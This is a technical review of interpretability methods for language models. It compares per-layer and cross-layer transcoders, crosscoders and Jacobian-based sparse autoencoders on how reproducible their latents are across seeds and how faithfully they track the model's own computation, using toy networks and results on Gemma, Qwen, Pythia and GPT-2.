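Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents recur across training runs because they match individual neurons in the MLP that the transcoder imitates. Each neuron has its own input and output weights. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely match the weights of the same neuron.

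They trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted latents whose encoder and decoder both had a match in the other run:

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared between runs | Neuron features among the shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (about 30%) | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 48% |

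Neuron features were the majority of shared latents at every size except the largest. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger increased the number of shared latents to only a little over twice as many. The final count of 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the MLP when each is counted twice because its activation can be positive or negative.

It makes sense that neuron features recur, because the neurons are part of the model and are the same in every run. But an analyst could have read these features directly from the MLP without training a transcoder. Only the other latents would justify the extra work, and most of them don't recur.

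Many of the latents that weren't neuron features had barely moved during training. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents, their encoder directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their own random starting values, compared with about zero for neuron features. Different seeds give different starting values, so latents that stay near them will differ between runs. This depends on the training recipe. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active latents moved away from their starting values, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found many shared JumpReLU latents that weren't neuron features.

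Neurons can't explain the crosscoder results as directly, because those crosscoders reconstruct the residual stream, not the output of a single MLP. But seed studies should check how many of the shared latents are just neurons if they use crosscoders on MLP outputs or cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose latents also predict the outputs of later MLPs.

### Cross-layer transcoders agree less than single-layer ones

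One seed study does include CLTs, though the comparison is a small part of a paper about a different method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained ordinary transcoders and CLTs on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used five seeds for each, about 4,000 latents, k = 16 and 500 million tokens. For each latent they took the highest cosine with any latent in another run and averaged the results:

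| Training objective | Single-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct each MLP's output | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Reproduce the model's final predictions | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The CLTs agreed less under both objectives, so making latents write to several layers doesn't automatically make them more reproducible. A likely reason is that latents at different layers can split the same output in different ways. Suppose latents at layers 1 and 2 both detect French text, and the MLP at layer 3 writes a vector of length 4 whenever the text is French. The layer-1 latent could supply the whole vector, the layer-2 latent could, or each could supply half. The prediction is the same in every case, and so is the number of active latents, because both are active anyway. Single-layer transcoders can't split the output across layers, because only layer-3 latents can predict the output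 of layer 3.

In preliminary work on two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. If transcoder latents recur across training runs largely because they resemble neurons, latents that write across layers should recur less. This is still a guess, because they didn't retrain these CLTs from other seeds.

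Part of the gap could also come from the measurement. Suppose two runs learn a latent whose decoder vectors have length 1 and the same direction at its main layer, but length 0.5 and unrelated directions at three later layers. The cosine between the two runs' concatenated decoder vectors is then 1/1.75, or 0.57. Comparing the decoder vectors layer by layer would avoid this problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement between seeds. They think a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that being faithful to how the network computes matters more than agreement. That ranking seems reasonable, but if an analyst wants to treat a particular latent as part of the model, it still matters that another run would have produced a different one.

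### The missing experiment

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on different checkpoints of the same language model, using three seeds, 400 million tokens and the sum penalty. They report the average number of active latents, the number that never fire and the effect on the model's loss. These metrics can't show whether the latents match across seeds, which the paper did not test. Matching the dictionaries would take little extra work and would extend the evidence beyond TopK crosscoders.

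We would need a larger experiment to find out whether a second layer helps. It could pair layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B with each of layers 13, 14, 16 and 20, and compare each pair with two copies of layer 12 and two copies of the other layer. It should also include an ordinary SAE trained on twice as many tokens, because a two-layer crosscoder takes about twice as much compute per token as an SAE with the same number of latents. Given how much training length matters, the extra tokens alone might close the gap.

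The experiment should remove the dominant direction in every version and compare the versions at similar reconstruction error and sparsity. Each version should have around ten seeds, with a different data order for each seed. Latents should be matched using only the layer-12 decoder vectors, which every version has except the copies of other layers. Those copies should be compared with the crosscoder's decoder vectors at the same layer. It would also help to check whether matched latents fire on the same tokens.

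If layers help because they represent the same features with different geometry, the advantage over the copies should grow as the layers get farther apart, at least until the features no longer persist between them. If there is no advantage at any distance, the 5.9 points probably came from layer 16 itself or from the training setup.

We can't check whether the runs agree on the right features in a real model, so the experiment also needs artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues' dataset, which has 80 generic features and 20 that lie in a single plane, would be a good starting point. The second layer could be a copy of the first, a linear function of it, or a version that adds a separate new direction for each of the 20 features. The theory predicts that, if the data has no noise, the first two versions won't help identify the 20 features but the third might.

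The dataset should also include pairs of features that always occur together, like the tree and the sidewalk. Each method would get two scores, one for agreement between runs and one for recovery of the true features. For the pairs, we would expect high agreement but low recovery, because every run could learn the same merged latent.

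## Does constraining the map between layers recover the model's own steps?

A crosscoder describes what several layers have in common, but not how the model computes a later layer from an earlier one. A transcoder describes the computation itself by predicting an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP and follow the calculation one latent at a time. This could rule out dictionaries that fit the activations but have little to do with how the model uses them.

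*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an encouraging controlled test on a network whose true features are known. The vectors that a transcoder wrote had an average cosine of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's decoder directions. The improvement is clear, but 0.709 is barely above the usual threshold for calling two directions a match.

### What each latent reads and writes

A latent in a per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of the MLP whose input it reads, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also writes to the output of every later MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their equations are

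a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1,ℓ a₁ + D_2,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream before the MLP at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the code at that layer, and D_k,ℓ is the decoder matrix from the latents at layer k to the MLP output at layer ℓ. The loss compares ŷ_ℓ with the true MLP output y_ℓ:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c aᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

The vector dᵢ concatenates all of latent i's decoder vectors, and c is a constant. Tanh rises steeply from 0 and then flattens just below 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active latents.

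When the CLT replaces the MLPs and the attention patterns are held fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph to trace one output of the model back to the words in the prompt.

Letting each latent write to several layers shortens these graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced all seven with latents at layer 1. If the later layers only strengthen an existing feature, as in cross-layer superposition, one latent that writes to all of them describes the computation better.

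The table compares the two designs on the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents each:

| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or prompt words rather than from reconstruction error. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt without passing through any error.

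Most of the gain in the replacement score probably comes from the shorter paths. If the CLT explains 80% of the input at each step, it explains 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, after 2.3 steps. For the per-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. Both results are close to the reported scores, so the CLT explains each step about as well as the per-layer transcoders do but has fewer steps. Having fewer steps is an advantage if the model's own paths are short, but a reason for concern if the CLT has shortened them.

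The largest CLT for the 18-layer model also matched the original model's next token on half of the test prompts, which excluded those that were easy for the model. CLTs did better on this test than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. But in an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs. Matching outputs may not show which design describes the computation better.

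Graph scores don't always follow accuracy either. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several CLTs on Qwen3-8B. A JumpReLU CLT left more variance unexplained than a CLT with a fixed number of active latents per layer (32.2% against 27.6%), but had a higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577). Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the JumpReLU CLT's larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths. Their own version, in which all layers share a budget of 360 active latents per token, had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902.

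### Mechanistic faithfulness

A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might not be faithful in this sense. In the per-layer graph for their Copenhagen example, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The CLT's graph does not show this exchange, so if it happens in the original model, the CLT has left out part of the computation.

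To measure faithfulness, the team corrected the replacement model's errors on a prompt, then made the same change to a latent in both the original model and the replacement and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger CLTs did no better. A graph may therefore describe a latent's effects well one or two layers later but poorly ten layers later.

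### A two-step computation in one step

Nobody knows the true steps in a real language model, so Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d.

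The network has two MLP layers. The first computes four values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both e and f are zero. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they don't, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

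This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The team trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer latents, and no second-layer latent ever fired. Four of the eight each respond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect that a pair is equal and cancel the intermediate values for that pair. Together, the eight latents work as a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network found the second step. Their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, although a, b, c and d were still available in the residual stream.

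We can tell the two accounts apart by deleting an intermediate value. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If we delete e before the second layer, the network computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT's account, latents that read a, b, c and d produce the answer directly, so deleting e should change nothing.

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on values other than 1 and −1. A simplified lookup table shows how a wrong prediction could arise. Among the 16 original inputs, a latent that computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) fires only for (1, −1, 1, −1), and three similar latents cover the other true cases. For the new input (2, −1, 1, 1), the network computes e = 2 and therefore i = 1, but all four lookup latents stay at zero, so the table outputs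 0.

Lange replied that faithfulness is still a stronger requirement than correct prediction. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly but use different steps, one using repeated addition and the other long multiplication. The commenter's standard is therefore too weak for deciding whether a latent corresponds to a step in the model, though it is reasonable for an analyst who only wants to forecast behavior.

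The toy network is also unusually easy to memorize. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a network of this design would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 1,024 latents for the true cases alone. For more complex computations, a CLT is more likely to memorize the common cases than to replace the whole calculation.

It is also unclear whether training produced the lookup table because it is sparser. Latents that copied the network's five neurons would need only 1.25 active latents per input on average: three for each of the four true inputs, one for each of the eight inputs where a single pair differs, and none for the rest. The trained CLT used about two. The comparison isn't exact, because the team standardized the activations before training, so an inactive neuron no longer had an output of zero. But the toy result alone shows only that training can end up at a shortcut.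 The argument that the loss favors shortcuts depends on how the loss penalizes decoder vectors.

### Why extra decoder vectors are cheap

A CLT pays for each active latent, but hardly anything for each additional layer that the latent writes to. Suppose an early latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 3. A later MLP output calls for a further vector of length 1. The early latent could write it, or a new latent at the later layer could. If the early latent writes it, its joined decoder length rises from 3 to √10, or 3.16. With c = 1, the added penalties (before multiplying by λ) are:

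| Who writes the extra vector | Penalty on | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early latent | joined length | tanh 3.16 − tanh 3 = 0.001 |
| Early latent | sum of lengths | tanh 4 − tanh 3 = 0.004 |
| New latent | either | tanh 1 = 0.76 |

The penalty for the new latent is hundreds of times larger. Under TopK, extra decoder vectors add no penalty, as in a crosscoder. The loss therefore favors using an early latent to predict a later output whenever it can do so reasonably well, whether or not the model computes something in between.

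Lange and colleagues suggested penalizing the sum of the lengths instead, which removes this advantage in crosscoders. But a commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active latents were spread over the layers. The table suggests why. Inside the tanh, the switch raises the penalty for the extra vector from 0.001 to 0.004, which is still negligible next to the 0.76 for a new latent. Without the tanh, the switch would raise it from 0.16 to 1, the same as the penalty for a new latent.

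Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. Latents could still skip steps within their five layers, but not jump from the start of the model to the end. Lange and colleagues had not tested this when they proposed it.

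### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their active latents should be concentrated in the early layers. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 under otherwise matched conditions, with 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with publicly available transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all of the contributions to the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily with depth.

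This evidence is indirect. A latent counts toward the layer it reads from, even if it writes mostly 20 layers later. A feature that appears early and then persists would produce the same pattern, and a CLT is meant to represent such a feature only once. The Gemma transcoders also came from different teams, so they probably differed in more than their design.

The pattern isn't universal either. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, the number of active latents peaked at 14.4 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last of the 36 layers. Their JumpReLU CLT peaked at the same layer. The middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct, so the number of active latents mostly followed reconstruction difficulty. The early layers did have more than their difficulty would suggest, with 13.8 at layer 3. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the low penalty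 for writing to later layers. The incentive to use early layers seems real, but how much it distorts a CLT depends on the model and the training recipe.

The most concrete disagreement concerns the MIT License, a short legal text that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. Lange and colleagues examined how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, latents for lists of present-tense verbs combine with latents for words about selling. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 newly written texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts, so they aren't specific to the license. Moderately suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The team found no counterpart in the CLT, where the important latents connected mainly to the first two layers.

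An analyst would conclude from the per-layer graph that the model applies general grammar and adds a correction for the memorized text, but from the CLT graph that it looks the text up. The suppression test favors the per-layer account because it changed the original model's output as expected from the label. But pushing on a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction, and Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

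### Per-layer transcoders can memorize too

Removing the cross-layer decoders doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained an ordinary transcoder on a layer that replaces each input with its absolute value. Two neurons per input do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, with the value 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a latent for that input, although the layer does not treat it specially. Sparsity favors this solution because one latent that has memorized the input replaces the three that would have to fire if the transcoder handled each position separately.

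Suppose the memorizing latent adds up the first three positions, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three. For the repeated input, it computes 3 − 2 = 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If we lower the first position to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), so it responds incorrectly to changes in the memorized input.

The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when we slightly change each input, captures this kind of error. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, and the memorizing latent disappeared. He warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian. He also warns that an exact match may not be desirable, because neurons that take part in several features add many small entries to the Jacobian that an analyst would not want to model.

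Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison on a real model, Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Almost all of that came from latents that copy individual neurons, and the remaining latents reached about 0.05. Superposition would lower these figures somewhat, as Olah expects, but it doesn't explain why the neuron copies do so much better. By this measure, most of what the transcoder learns beyond those copies doesn't resemble the MLP's own computation.

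They also kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the MLP's output. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction without mattering to the model's behavior.

CLT latents that write across layers resemble neurons less closely, which Shabalin and Piotrowski also take as a tentative sign that these connections are unfaithful. This is weak evidence, because even a correct latent couldn't closely match a neuron in one MLP if it represented work done by several.

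Olah notes that a per-layer transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far its steps can stray from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every MLP's output, but a latent at layer 1 can supply part of the output at layer 18 directly, with no intermediate steps to check against the model's.

### Sparse connections instead of shared features

The methods so far make latents reproduce a layer's output. Another family gives each layer its own dictionary and favors dictionaries in which each latent affects only a few latents at the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues introduced an early example in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Their method finds the main directions of variation at each layer, rescales them to equal variance, and rotates them to align with the singular vectors of the Jacobian to the next layer. These vectors are perpendicular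 directions ranked by how strongly they affect the next layer. The method drops directions with almost no effect.

The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition, but its answer is essentially unique as long as no two directions have equally strong effects. It worked well on a small image classifier, where it needed fewer connections than principal component analysis at every layer and isolated a single direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Results were mixed on networks trained to do modular addition. On GPT-2, the connections stayed fairly dense and the directions were no easier to interpret than principal components, so an essentially unique answer does not guarantee that a method has found a language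 model's features.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for superposition. They train one TopK SAE on an MLP's input x and another on its output y, with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here Jᵢⱼ is the change in output latent i for a small change in input latent j, when the output latents are computed by decoding the input latents, running the MLP and encoding its output. Only k latents are active on each side, so at most k² entries can be nonzero, or 1,024 for the k = 32 they used. The added assumption is that each output feature depends on only a few input features.

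Constraining the map between layers can exclude dictionaries that a shared code allows. Suppose "tree" and "sidewalk" always occur together, with strengths s and t that vary but never differ by more than a factor of two. Latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the input correctly, but latents along (2, 1) and (1, 2) also fit every example with two positive activations. Now suppose the MLP writes s² and t² along two new directions. The squares aren't proportional to the strengths, so a crosscoder needs separate latents for the output, and either pair still fits the input.

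The connections distinguish the two pairs. In the correct dictionary, changing the "tree" latent affects only s² and changing the "sidewalk" latent affects only t², which makes two connections. In the rival dictionary, s = 4 and t = 5 correspond to activations of 1 and 2. Changing either activation changes both s and t, and therefore both squares, which makes four connections. Choosing different output directions could remove the extra connections for one token, but not for all tokens, because the size of each effect depends on s and t.

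The example works only if the layer is nonlinear and the strengths vary separately. If the MLP were linear, the output directions could turn along with the input directions, and each rival latent would affect exactly one output latent. Requiring sparse connections would then rule out no more alternatives than requiring a shared code does. If the strengths were always equal, the merged latent would have the fewest connections.

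On Pythia-410M, the Jacobian penalty made the connections much sparser, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality and similar interpretability scores. The team repeated the training on copies of the model with random weights. Even without the penalty, the connections were sparser in the trained model than in the random copies, and the penalty improved sparsity more in the trained model. This comparison shows that the method picks up something the model learned, but not that the connections it finds are the right ones.

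A small Jacobian entry doesn't prove that two latents are unconnected, because a larger change in the input latent might still affect the output latent. To check, Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1, a large change when the typical activation is 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted. This supports the Jacobian as a measure of connection, but the closer the MLP is to being linear overall, the fewer rival dictionaries the penalty can exclude. It's unclear how close the MLP is, because the test changed one latent at a time on a given token, and the connections may differ from token to token.

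*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) encourages sparse connections through the architecture instead of a penalty. In its staircase SAEs, each layer can use all the latents of the earlier layers plus a new set of its own, so a feature that persists across layers can keep the same latent. The layers share encoder and decoder weights and differ only in their offsets, which builds in the assumption that a persistent feature keeps its direction. That assumption fits poorly with the drift in direction that crosscoders show.

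The SCALAR benchmark ranks the connections between two SAEs by importance, removes the weakest step by step, and records how far the model's predictions move from the original. The absolute score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections. For a four-layer toy model, the table compares staircase SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs. The number of possible connections follows from the architecture:

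| Transformer block | Possible connections | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 7% better | 53% better |
| 2 | 6 times | 65% worse | 73% better |
| 3 | 12 times | 107% worse | 83% better |
| 4 | 20 times | 126% worse | 89% better |
| All blocks | – | 29% worse | 63% better |

At block 4, the area for staircase SAEs is more than twice as large as for ordinary SAEs, but they have 20 times as many possible connections, and dividing by that number gives an 89% improvement. Fillingham and colleagues consider this relative score fairer because it accounts for the larger dictionaries, but they acknowledge that latents that never fire can inflate it. The absolute score, which is the undivided area, seems more relevant to an analyst who has to read the graph, because it reflects how many connections the model's behavior requires. Across the feedforward blocks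 alone, staircase SAEs improved on both scores, by 19% and 60%. On GPT-2, the team reports a relative improvement of 38.7%.

They also tested Jacobian SAEs across the toy model's MLPs, where the total score was 8.5% better than for ordinary SAEs. Scores improved at the middle two layers but got worse at the first and last. If sparse connections were a general property of the model's own features, we would expect gains at every layer, though poor tuning may explain the worse score at the first layer.

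Sparse connections may still not match the model's own steps. GPT-2 seems to compute its "Estonia" feature from two earlier features, so a faithful pair of dictionaries would have two connections leading to "Estonia". But if the earlier dictionary had its own "Estonia" latent, which fired whenever both earlier features were present, one connection would be enough. The encoder would then combine the features, a step the model performs in its MLP, much as the CLT's first-layer latents did in the XOR network. A penalty on connections favors this version because it uses fewer connections.
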